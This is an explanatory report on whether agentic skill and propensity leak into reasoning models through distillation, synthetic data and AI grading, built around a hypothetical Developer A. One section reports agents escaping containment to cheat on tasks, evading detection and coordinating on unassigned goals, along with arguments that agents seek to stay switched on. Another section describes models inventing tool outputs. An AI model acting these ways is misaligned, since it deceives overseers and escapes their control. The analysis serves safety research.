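# How agentic skill can pass into reasoning models through distillation and synthetic data

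## The decision to leave out agent training, and how it can fail

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into language models that work this way. Some researchers would prefer a model that reasons well about hard questions but has not been trained to act. A developer can make it a policy to leave out agent training.

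Developers often train new language models on text that older models wrote, and use older models to grade the new ones' answers. If an older model was trained as an agent, the new model may pick up some of its agentic skill along with its reasoning, and the developer may end up with an ability it had decided not to build. Few experiments have tested exactly this, so much of the evidence comes from related questions.

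### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers make one in stages. In pretraining, they run a huge body of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the piece that came next at each position gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned facts, languages and a fair amount of programming. It is not yet much use as an assistant, because it may continue a user's question with more questions instead of answering it.

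Fine-tuning continues the same arithmetic on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so nobody has to write good ones in advance. A person, a checking program or another model scores the answers, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers, usually because its developer rewarded it in training for solving problems whose answers can be checked. This working is called a reasoning trace. A trace for a competition maths problem can run to many pages, with false starts and corrections, but the model is only writing text, without changing any files or interacting with websites.

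In agent training, the developer connects the model to an outside environment, such as a computer terminal or a web browser, through a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model lists the files, opens one, runs the tests, reads the error, edits a line and runs the tests again. A program then checks whether the tests pass, and training makes the whole chain of choices more or less probable depending on the result. A trajectory is the ordered record of the reasoning, actions and observations in one such run. Fine-tuning a model on another agent's trajectories, without the trial and error, is also agent training. The model gains agentic skill, the ability to complete multi-step tasks by acting. It may also gain agentic propensity, a tendency to take the initiative without being asked, and a model can have a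 lot of one and little of the other.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also train the student to match those. If the teacher gives one next word a probability of 70% and another 20%, the student learns both probabilities rather than just the word that was sampled. Synthetic data is the wider term, covering any training text that a model wrote, rewrote or selected. When the student learns from plain text, the training calculation is the same as in pretraining, whether the text came from a person, a model with agent training or a model without it.

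### Why withhold agent training?

One reason to leave out agent training is the recently reported misbehavior of AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is the best-known advocate of building powerful AI without agency. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, including cyber attacks.

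There is also an older theoretical argument, set out at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. Nobody yet knows how to specify goals for such a system so that it avoids unwanted behaviour, and the danger grows with its abilities. The paper therefore argues that much of what people want from AI, including scientific hypotheses and the design of experiments, does not need an agent.

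Their alternative is the Scientist AI, a system designed only to estimate how probable statements are. It is now the main project of LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The design starts from an account of agency. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, names three pillars of agency, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

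Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that fits its data in the standard way has no such preference, but it gains one if someone gives one class double weight. The third pillar, intelligence, covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from knowledge.

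The Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two pillars of agency. Its only "action" is to report a probability, and its training is supposed to give it no stake in what happens next. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that removing one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control. They restrict two anyway, because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin of safety.

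### Agency that nobody put there

A developer who decides not to build an agent could still end up with one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect from the system's outputs. They trace it to two ordinary parts of training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people, who have drives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this second step as training a model to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, only in the sense that those consequences influence what it produces.

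The first of these matters more for inheritance. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model that only samples words according to the statistics of human language will often behave like an agent, because the people who wrote the text were agents. LawZero also cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models become more likely to reproduce bad behaviour after training on text that merely mentions it. Bengio's group is worried about human text, but if text can carry its writers' habits, the same worry applies to text from models that have spent much of their training acting in environments. That step is an inference, and how far it holds would have to be tested.

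The Scientist AI has a defence against each source. The first, contextualization, transforms the training text to separate facts from reports of what somebody said. Direct measurements, outputs of executed programs and proven results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a record of who wrote it and when. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a statement about what Ptolemy wrote, and the model has to infer whether he was right. An expression of ambition becomes evidence about its author, so training does not push the model to express ambition itself. The second defence, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the model's predictions on the world.

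In 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve, but they say they do not provide a finished algorithm for applying it to a web-sized body of text. The choice of tool matters because a developer that used an existing language model to do the rewriting would be training on that model's output throughout.

Their safety theorem shows where borrowed material would hurt. They sort all possible Predictors (their name for the central component) into bands according to how well each one meets the training objective. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it, with safety checks in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit. Write R for the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C for the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

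probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require a great many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms its users only if the Predictor wrongly passes 100 critical messages for each of 100 people. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The authors expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

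Both expectations depend on the model not having learned from an agent. The sparsity argument assumes that the network's initial weights are unstructured, so Bengio and colleagues do not begin from a pre-trained language model, though they suggest doing so in experiments for comparison. A trained agent's weights would already have structure. There is also little reason to expect a student that has copied a coherent agent to make independent errors. The theorem does not need independence, but without something like it the case for a tiny R is much weaker.

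The guarantees also cover only the Predictor, and the authors say explicitly that somebody could still use it as part of an agentic system. The 2025 paper describes how a person could do this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and feeding the results back in. None of this can yet be tested on a finished system, because the Scientist AI is still being built. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the Scientist AI's core components at scale.

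Merely leaving out agent training is much more modest than following the Scientist AI design. A developer can keep ordinary pretraining, chat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths problems, several of which that design rules out. This narrower policy, called "the exclusion" from here on, is easier to adopt but has fewer defences against anything that comes in with the data.

### The case against

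Many people doubt that useful reasoning and agency can stay separate for long. Planning is a kind of reasoning that looks for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed. A competitive system would also have to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds, and a developer that forgoes all this may lose to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems. In their 2026 paper, they reply that explicit, auditable code around the model, or people, can do the acting while the model only predicts. This shows how a system could act without a goal-directed model inside it, but not that it would keep up with a model trained to act from end to end. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

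### Developer A

A hypothetical company, Developer A, wants a reasoning model for scientific questions and has decided to leave out agent training. It forbids its staff to connect the model to tool environments, to run reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks in which the model acts, or to train the model on recorded agent runs, no matter who produced them.

A then builds its model in a fairly ordinary way. It pretrains from scratch on a recent web crawl. It has an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) solve maths and science problems, and fine-tunes its own model on 500,000 of the resulting reasoning traces. The last stage is reinforcement learning on written answers that no program can check, so A uses a second open-weight model to grade them. Both open-weight models had extensive agent training at the laboratories that made them. Perhaps nobody at A asked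 about this, or somebody did and decided that it could not matter because the traces contain only maths and science.

This kind of borrowing saves a lot of time. Thomson Reuters, the information company, went further than A and built its Thomson-1.0 models directly on the weights of two open-weight Qwen models. Development took three months from the first experiments.

As far as its staff know, A has kept all three of its bans, and it could announce in good faith that it gave its model no agent training. Whether the model is free of what such training produces is a separate question. The answer depends on leakage, the agentic skill or propensity that a student has only because its teacher was agent-trained, and measuring that takes a comparison with a student whose teacher was not. A's choices open at least five routes:

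- The reasoning traces may display habits of planning, checking and recovering from errors that the teacher picked up while acting.
- The same traces may pass on traits of the teacher that no reader could find in the text, an effect known as subliminal transfer.
- The grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble a good agent's work, and reinforcement learning will then push A's model towards them.
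- The web crawl probably contains agent runs that people have posted online, which would break the third ban without anybody at A noticing, along with model-written text that nobody has labelled.
- Both open-weight models have a lineage, the earlier models and datasets from which they descend, and A has no record of it.

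## What counts as inherited agentic skill

Whether a model has inherited agentic skill depends on what the tester counts as skill and which other model the tester compares it with. Suppose Developer A did not set out to build an agent, but an outside tester connects its model to a terminal and it fixes 30 of 100 software bugs. A model that had learned only from human text and maths problems might have fixed 25 of them, and A's model might have fixed only 10 if the tester had used a clumsier harness.

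### Four things a student might pick up

A model may inherit agentic skill, but it may also inherit agentic propensity, a tendency to act that shows only when acting is optional. For example, if a user asks why a test fails, one model explains the failure, while another also edits the file and reruns the test.

A student can also learn just the format of tool calls. A harness can run only commands it can parse, so an agent must write the tool's name and arguments in a fixed pattern. A model can master this pattern and still call the wrong tool every time. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) plots correct call syntax separately from the number of turns a model takes with its tools, for models that learned to use tools on maths problems.

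Format can also hide skill a model already has. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), a reasoning model set to high effort scored 29.1% without native function calling (an interface for structured tool calls) and 47.7% with it. On a separate function-calling benchmark, native calling raised the score of OpenAI's o1 only from 36% to 41% in multi-turn environments. Testers therefore can't adjust scores for format by a fixed amount, and have to give every model they compare the same interface, preferably one that suits them all.

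The remaining possibility is latent ability, which hardly shows in a first test but appears after a little further training. A test of the model as shipped will miss it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

### Three hard cases

Some software repair systems follow a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose its own. A program prompts the model to name the files that probably contain the bug, shows it those files, and prompts it for an edit. It may also prompt for a test that reproduces the bug. The model answers each prompt in a single turn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, trained a model for this kind of workflow, known as Agentless. The model resolved 60.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. For each issue, the workflow generated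 40 candidate fixes and 40 tests, then picked the best fix.

That score doesn't measure agentic skill in the sense used here, because the workflow around the model decides every next step. But the model may well have latent ability, since it has practised finding faults and writing repairs, which an agent also needs to do. Developer A's second ban, on reinforcement learning in multi-step tasks where the model acts, would not obviously stop A from training a model this way.

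If a model with no tools tells a user that it ran a Python script and got 4.37, it has reproduced the way an agent reports its work, but this doesn't count as agentic skill. The model may have picked up the habit from an agent-trained teacher, though there are other explanations. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) describes similar behaviour in reasoning models that did have an environment to work in. They often wrote out present and future actions together and made up the observations instead of waiting for real ones. A false report like this would be a good reason to search the model's training data for agent transcripts, but it wouldn't prove that the data contained any.

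The third case is a model that acts well only in a good harness. It might fix few bugs in a bare terminal but many more when the harness shortens long outputs and restores files after a bad edit. The model then deserves only part of the credit, because the harness does some of the recovery. It still deserves some, since a weaker model might do badly even with the same harness.

### Competence, and leakage as a difference

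Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, deal with this by assigning competence to the whole working system. They write an agent as A = (M, R, H), where M is the model, R is the set of reusable resources outside it (such as saved notes and scripts), and H is the harness. Their definition of agentic competence is then

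Comp(A; P, E, B) = the average, over tasks q drawn from P, of u(q, τ(A, q, E; B)).

Here P is a distribution of tasks, E is the environment and B is the budget, such as a limit on the number of actions. The trace τ is the full record of what the agent did and what changed as a result. The utility function u scores the trace against the task. In the simplest case u is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so competence is the success rate, but u can also deduct for wasted resources. Because competence is an average over many tasks, one impressive transcript is evidence of competence but doesn't establish it.

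Leakage follows by subtraction. Take two students, M₁ and M₀, alike in everything except that M₁'s teacher had agent training and M₀'s teacher had none. Put both in the same harness with the same resources. Then

leakage = Comp((M₁, R, H); P, E, B) − Comp((M₀, R, H); P, E, B).

Luo and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction to find what one component contributes to a distilled agent, restoring that component's earlier version and holding the rest fixed. For claims about a particular teacher signal, they also want a comparison with other supervision of equal volume and training budget.

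Suppose, in this invented example, that each student attempts 1,000 tasks with a limit of 50 actions per task. The student of the agent-trained teacher completes 310, and the student of the agent-free teacher completes 240. A third copy of the same starting model, with no teacher, completes 180. A developer who compared only the agent-trained teacher's student with the untaught copy would report a gain of 13 percentage points from distillation. Leakage accounts for 7 of those points. The other 6 come from reasoning traces that a teacher without agent training could also have supplied.

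The standard error of the 7-point difference is about 2 points if the results on different tasks are independent. With 100 tasks, it would be over 6 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither figure accounts for random variation between training runs, so a careful tester would train each student several times.

The harness can also change how much leakage a test finds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two students score 12% and 10% in a bare terminal. Leakage there is 2 points, compared with 7 in the better harness. Luo and colleagues calculate such interactions as the difference between the two differences, which here is 7 − 2 = 5 points. Testing only in the bare terminal would miss most of the leakage.

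It is hard to train students that differ only in whether their teacher had agent training. Agent training may also make a teacher better at maths, and the students would then differ for a reason unrelated to acting. One approach is to take two copies of a reasoning model, give agent training to only one, and have both solve the same problems. The tester can then match the two sets of traces for correctness and length before training the students on them.

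The same subtraction works for propensity if u records whether the model acted without being asked, on tasks where acting was optional.

### Counting demonstrations

Latent ability needs a second measure, because two students can fail equally at first and then learn at very different speeds. The tester fine-tunes each student on growing numbers of recorded agent runs and notes how many it needs to reach a fixed score. All the figures in this example are invented:

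| Agent runs used for fine-tuning | Student of the agent-trained teacher | Student of the agent-free teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 30% | 9% |
| 400 | 35% | 18% |
| 1,600 | 38% | 30% |

With no demonstrations, the students score the same, so the first measure gives a leakage of zero. But one student needs 100 runs to reach 30% and the other needs 1,600, sixteen times as many. The ratio depends on the target. At a target of 38%, it can't be computed, because the agent-free teacher's student never reaches 38% in the table. The tester should therefore fix the target in advance, and both students should train on the same runs in the same order.

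### How much comes from reasoning alone?

In both examples, the student of the agent-free teacher had some agentic skill. Web pretraining data includes many manuals and forum threads in which people explain how they fix things, and reasoning training then rewards checking one's work and going back after a mistake. A model can therefore have some agentic skill without an agent-trained teacher. Because of this baseline problem, A's model could score 30% with no leakage, and only a comparison with the twin student would show that.

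Kimi-Dev provides the most detailed evidence on how far such training transfers. Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Base in three stages. The first used about 150 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of GitHub bug fixes and synthetic data. In the second, the model imitated traces that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for single workflow steps. The third used reinforcement learning on code edits, with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on test results.

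They then fine-tuned four versions of the model, the original and the one produced by each stage, on between 100 and 5,016 agent runs recorded from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested each version in a harness where it had to choose its own steps. With 100 runs, or about 8 million tokens, the fully trained model matched the best score of the original model, which the original reached with the full set of about 400 million tokens. With all 5,016 runs, the fully trained model resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. It also kept making progress beyond 70 turns, whereas the original model levelled off at around 50.

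So latent ability can be large, and the second measure can detect it, but it is less clear what that ability consisted of. Yang and colleagues counted the successes each agent would have had over three runs if it had submitted its first completed fix, before rerunning the tests. The count was 484 for agents built on the original model and 605 for those built on the fully trained one. Later steps added 94 and 113 successes, respectively. Better first fixes therefore account for 121 of the extra successes, and the later cycle of testing and revising for only 19. Yang and colleagues call this analysis coarse, since the later part also includes writing tests. Still, most of the carry-over looks like better bug fixing, with fairly little from better use of feedback.

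Kimi-Dev also had agent training, since about 10 billion tokens of its first stage were simulated agent runs, in which another Qwen model searched and opened files through made-up tools. The developers repeated their synthetic data four times, so these runs made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. The model that had completed only this first stage fell behind the later ones only when fine-tuning data was extremely scarce. With 200 or more runs to fine-tune on, it was about level with them. Much of the saving may therefore come from the stage that contained agent runs, and the experiment doesn't show how much the fixed workflow would have achieved by itself.

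Later evidence suggests that much agentic skill does not come from reasoning training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex's Alice AI team, describes a model that went through reasoning training with no tool-use data. After the same brief agent fine-tuning, it did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. The two models came from different laboratories, so this result alone is weak evidence. But when Yandex added tool-use runs to pretraining, the gap narrowed substantially, and the new model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. In another comparison, models with agentic data in pretraining learned more stably during later reinforcement learning and reached higher final performance. The report gives no scores for these comparisons.

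Yandex reports scores for the model before and after its full reasoning stage, with the same fine-tuning added to both versions. SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, while a function-calling benchmark rose only from 67.8% to 69.2%. Yandex describes the stage as covering both reasoning and agentic interaction, so the 23-point gain on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects both. That makes these figures less useful as the baseline than they would be if the stage had contained only reasoning.

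DeepSeek-R1 suggests a lower baseline. *The Danger of Overthinking* notes that R1 was not trained with extensive reinforcement learning on software engineering, and that it performs about as well on software benchmarks as DeepSeek-V3, which did not have R1's long reasoning training. So a big improvement in mathematical reasoning need not bring a comparable improvement in agentic work.

The choice of tasks affects the baseline too. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares agents that work with images and text against a reasoner from the same family of base models, trained on data from the same pool but not on any tool-calling runs. The study also tested the agents with their tools forbidden. Most of the problems that the agents solved with tools could also be solved in at least one of the two tool-free settings. Testing for leakage with such problems would mostly measure reasoning,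 so the test needs tasks whose answers depend on something the model can only find out by acting.

This reasoner is close to the twin that a leakage test requires, but it matches only in base model family and data pool. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) includes another useful control, in which language models get the same tool harness as the trained agents but no agentic training. Both designs vary the model's own training. A leakage test has to vary the teacher's training instead, and the control student's teacher must have no agent-trained ancestors. A released reasoning model with no agent training of its own may not qualify as that teacher, because it may have such ancestors.

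### The argument

The case that inheritance undermines the exclusion has four premises:

1. The exclusion is meant to limit what the finished model can do or tends to do as an agent. Leaving out a training stage is only the means.
2. The outputs of agent-trained teachers carry agentic skill into students that train on them.
3. Developers cannot easily avoid such outputs.
4. The student gains materially more agentic skill or propensity than it would have had from reasoning training and human text alone.

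Therefore, unless the developer controls where its training data, grades and starting weights come from, the exclusion is nominal, because it describes the developer's own training runs and provides little information about the model.

Premise 2 rests on experiments with recorded runs, reasoning traces and grades, and premise 3 rests on what web text and public datasets contain. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 2, because a teacher's traces could be full of agentic habits that the student would have learned anyway from human programmers. Premise 4 also has the least support so far. Kimi-Dev, the Yandex experiments and *With Tools or Because of Tools?* all vary the model's own training or its access to tools, and none of them varies only the teacher's agent training.

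### Is the exclusion about skills at all?

A defender of the exclusion can reply to premise 1 that the danger comes from goals, and that skill without goals is just knowledge. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2026 paper, between a system that honestly predicts what agents will do and one that chooses its predictions to influence events. A system that only predicts can still understand planning and deception in detail. By this standard, a model that has learned how a good agent fixes bugs has learned a fact about the world.

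This reply works for the Scientist AI, whose training is designed to keep goals out, but Developer A's training has no such safeguard. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text pushes the student towards whatever patterns the text contains, and nothing in the process separates skill from propensity. A developer who cares only about goals should therefore run the leakage test on propensity. The reply does narrow the argument, because if skill leaked and propensity did not, such a developer could fairly say that its exclusion had worked.

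Another reply is that the exclusion restricts the training process and doesn't guarantee results. Such rules can be worth having. For example, Bengio and colleagues' requirement of consequence-invariance restricts how training may select a model without limiting how much the model knows. But agent training selected the teacher for the results of its actions, and a student that copies the teacher indirectly receives the product of that selection. If the rule is meant to keep that kind of selection from shaping the model, it has to cover the teacher as well.

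### Is the gain material?

One possible objection to premise 4 is that reasoning training already supplies most of the skill, so a teacher's agent training adds little. Yandex's results are evidence against this, but they are inconclusive without scores. The objection also does little to support excluding agent training, because if a model became a capable agent through reasoning training alone, the exclusion would achieve little whatever the teacher's history. The developer would have to limit the reasoning training itself.

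A more practical objection is that anyone who wants an agent can easily make one. The 5,016 runs used for Kimi-Dev are public, so a student model that needs only 100 of them saves its new owner little more than some computing time. This objection is largely right for open-weight models and ordinary coding tasks. It is weaker for tasks where good demonstrations are scarce, and for models that only their developer hosts and can fine-tune. It also does not address propensity, because a user whose model starts taking actions unasked did not choose this, unlike a user who adds agent training.

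A developer could also commit before testing to a limit for what counts as "material", such as 5 points of leakage or a fourfold saving in demonstrations (both figures invented). In the earlier example, the leakage was 7 points with a standard error of 2, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 11. Even with 1,000 tasks per student, the tester could say with some confidence that skill had leaked, but not that the leakage exceeded the 5-point limit.

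## Learning from recorded agent runs

The most direct way to pass agentic skill from one model to another is to train the second on recorded runs of the first. This would break Developer A's third ban, so A would not do it knowingly. The method still matters to A because laboratories use versions of it to build the models that A might use as teachers, and because some of the data it produces doesn't look like an agent run.

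### From the teacher's run to the student's weights

The developer first collects tasks with results that a program can check, connects the teacher to a harness and saves everything that happens. It then discards the failures. In a coding task these are the runs whose final edit fails the tests, and in a maths task the runs that end in a wrong answer. Finally, it fine-tunes the student to predict what the teacher thought and did at each step. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, use this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

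loss = − average over runs of Σₜ log S(rₜ, aₜ | x, hₜ).

Here x is the task, rₜ and aₜ are the teacher's reasoning and action at step t, and hₜ is everything before that step, including earlier observations. S is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's choice. Suppose the teacher opened a configuration file after a failed test. If the student assigned that step a probability of 0.8, the step adds 0.22 to the loss. If the student assigned it 0.1, the step adds 2.3, and training adjusts the student more strongly to make the step more probable.

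The student reads the observations as part of hₜ, but the loss has no term for predicting them because they came from the environment, not the teacher. Park, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* that a student trained to predict them would learn to reproduce content the environment should supply. Ordinary pretraining does not exclude tool outputs from the loss, so a model would learn to write them too if agent runs slipped into a web crawl. This is one possible reason some models claim to have run a script when they have no tools.

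### What small students gain

Kang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, as their teacher. The students were models from the same series with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The teacher worked on 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 maths problems, writing a thought and Python code at each step. The harness returned the code's output or, when the teacher searched, passages from Wikipedia. Kang and colleagues collected one run per question and dropped those with wrong answers. For comparison, they trained other copies of each student on the teacher's written reasoning, with no tools.

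They tested the students on eight sets of questions, six of which differed from the training sets. These are the average scores:

| Student's parameters | Tools, no training on runs | Tools, trained on runs | No tools, trained on reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.8% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.9% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| 3 billion | 21.2% | 33.6% | 27.7% |
| 7 billion | 36.5% | 39.9% | 33.5% |

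A student trained on agent runs roughly matched the next larger student trained on reasoning text, as the 3-billion-parameter model did with the 7-billion one. The smallest student needed two refinements to do this, which raised its score to 21.9%. One refinement has the student write eight candidate actions for each step and choose one whose output most of them agree on, so part of the improvement comes from extra computation at test time.

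This comparison also gives search and Python to only one side. The first two columns of scores are better evidence of what training on runs does, because both groups had the tools. The training added 17 points for the smallest student and 20 for the next, but only about 3 for the largest. Most of the untrained small models failed because their code was wrong or the harness couldn't parse it, so much of their gain may have come from learning the format. The 7-billion-parameter model could already use the tools when prompted. Developer A's reasoning model could presumably use them at least as well, although these tasks allowed only five steps and longer ones may leave more to learn.

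The teacher in this experiment acted as an agent because Kang and colleagues prompted it to work in a cycle of thoughts, code and observations. They did not train it as an agent themselves. Their result therefore shows that recorded runs pass on agentic skill, but it doesn't measure leakage. It also supports the wording of A's ban, which covers recorded runs no matter who produced them.

How the teacher opened its agent runs affected how readily the students used tools. When the teacher solved a problem in writing, it usually began with a plan, but as an agent it tended to start calculating at once. Kang and colleagues therefore made it begin its agent runs with the first step of a written solution. Students trained on these runs searched Wikipedia less often, perhaps because they had learned to state facts from memory while planning.

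### Failed runs also teach

Developers usually keep only successful runs so that the student doesn't copy mistakes. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this filter. They sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from a public collection of about 25,000 software repair runs, 39% of which had fixed the bug. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different combinations of these runs and tested each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

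The original model resolved 7.0% of the issues, according to an earlier paper that used the same harness. After training on the successful runs it resolved 30.9%, and after training on all 10,000 runs it resolved 28.5%. Slinko and colleagues then tried to use the helpful parts of the failed runs. They had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label every step of those runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. They kept the harmful steps in the text that the student read but excluded them from the loss, so that the student could learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. With this method the student resolved 32.2% of the issues, 1.3 points more than with successful runs alone (95% range 0.4 to 2.3).

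Claude's labels were rough. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 58.6% of the time, and it identified only 28% of the harmful steps. A more accurate critic might improve the method further.

Slinko and colleagues also trained the model on the 5,000 failed runs alone, with no labels, and it resolved 28.5% of the issues on average over three training runs. This was nearly all the improvement, even though none of the runs it learned from had solved the task. The result makes sense if a failed run consists mostly of sound steps, such as finding the right file and running the tests. In 20 failed runs that Slinko and colleagues checked by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. A developer that removed only successful agent runs from its data would therefore leave in most of what a model could learn from such runs.

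### Seventy-eight demonstrations

Even a small amount of contamination would defeat the exclusion if a few dozen runs were enough to make an agent. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) appears to show something close to this. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 78 tasks in software development and research, repeating each task until it succeeded. The recorded runs averaged 42,400 tokens. A student model fine-tuned on them scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agency comes from careful selection of demonstrations, not from their number.

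But the student was GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters that had scored 45.1% before this training. Xiao and colleagues list it among models designed specifically for agentic work and credit it with a tool-calling success rate of 90.6%. Their experiment therefore shows that 78 runs can improve an existing agent by 28 points on one benchmark, but not that they can turn a model without agent training into an agent. Repeating the experiment on GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller model from the same family, raised its score from 17.0% to 34.3%, but this result has the same limitation.

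The gain also looks narrow. On the seven other benchmarks reported, the student's average with tools rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. The same student scored only 47.8% on AgencyBench after training on 10,000 runs from another collection, and 29.2%, well below its starting score, after training on 260 runs from a third. This suggests that how closely the demonstrations match the test matters a lot. The query that Xiao and colleagues give as an example, a board game built in five stages, closely resembles one of AgencyBench's ten tasks, so their demonstrations may have matched the test very well.

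Kimi-Dev also needed few recorded runs, but it had already trained on simulated ones. Neither result shows how many recorded runs a reasoning model would need if it had never trained on any agent runs.

### Where copying breaks down

A student that learns by imitation trains only on situations the teacher got into. If the student deletes a file that the teacher would have left alone, it has no recorded run that shows how to continue without that file. Its next step is then more likely to be wrong too, and each wrong step takes it further from its training data.

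Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, restate a classical result about how fast this can get worse. Assume that in situations the teacher reaches, the student departs from the teacher's choice with a probability of at most ε per step. For a task of H steps, then,

student's expected errors ≤ teacher's expected errors + ε × H(H − 1) / 2.

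The second term grows with the square of the task's length because a mistake can occur at any step and, in the worst case, every later step is also wrong. With ε at 1%, this term adds at most 0.45 errors over 10 steps and 12.25 over 50. A student that detects and corrects its mistakes will make fewer errors than this, which is one reason to keep examples of recovery in the training data.

If ε instead measures how often the student departs from the teacher in situations the student itself reaches, the extra term is only ε × H, or 0.5 errors over 50 steps. The two bounds can't be compared directly, because the second ε may be much harder to keep small. Lyu and colleagues also warn that their result depends on its assumptions and does not guarantee that the problem disappears. Still, the result explains why developers want to train a student on its own runs.

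In Lyu and colleagues' method, the student explores and the teacher corrects it. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from a series they describe as not built for multi-step agentic tasks. The student first learned the basic cycle from complete teacher runs, which made up a fifth of the data. It then attempted new tasks alone. When an answer was wrong, the teacher found the first bad step and rewrote only that one, and the student continued from there. If the student then succeeded, the corrected run became training data. Most tasks needed at most one correction.

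Reinforcement learning then restarted the student just before one of its old mistakes, so that it had fewer steps left in which to go wrong. The student received the largest reward for solving the task. If it failed, it received a smaller reward for reproducing the teacher's correction, or a still smaller one for only avoiding its original error.

Averaged over eight maths and factual benchmarks, a student that only copied complete teacher runs scored 43.0. Imitating corrected runs raised the score to 46.1, still 5 points below the teacher's 51.1. The reinforcement learning stage then raised it to 52.3, slightly above the teacher, although the student was a tenth of the teacher's size. A student that copied runs and then had ordinary reinforcement learning over whole tasks reached 48.2.

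Developer A's bans would rule all of this out, because the student acts in an environment, but the method would be hard to spot in A's data. In a typical corrected run, the teacher wrote one step and the student wrote the others, so an inventory of training text by author would list nearly all of it under A's own model. The final score also shows that the teacher's skill does not cap the student's once the student starts to act and learn from results.

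### When the teacher only scores

On-policy distillation takes the teacher's text out altogether. The student produces the run, and the teacher reads it and supplies the probabilities that it would have given at each position. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities S are from the teacher's probabilities T:

D(S ‖ T) = the sum over all tokens y of S(y) × log( S(y) / T(y) ).

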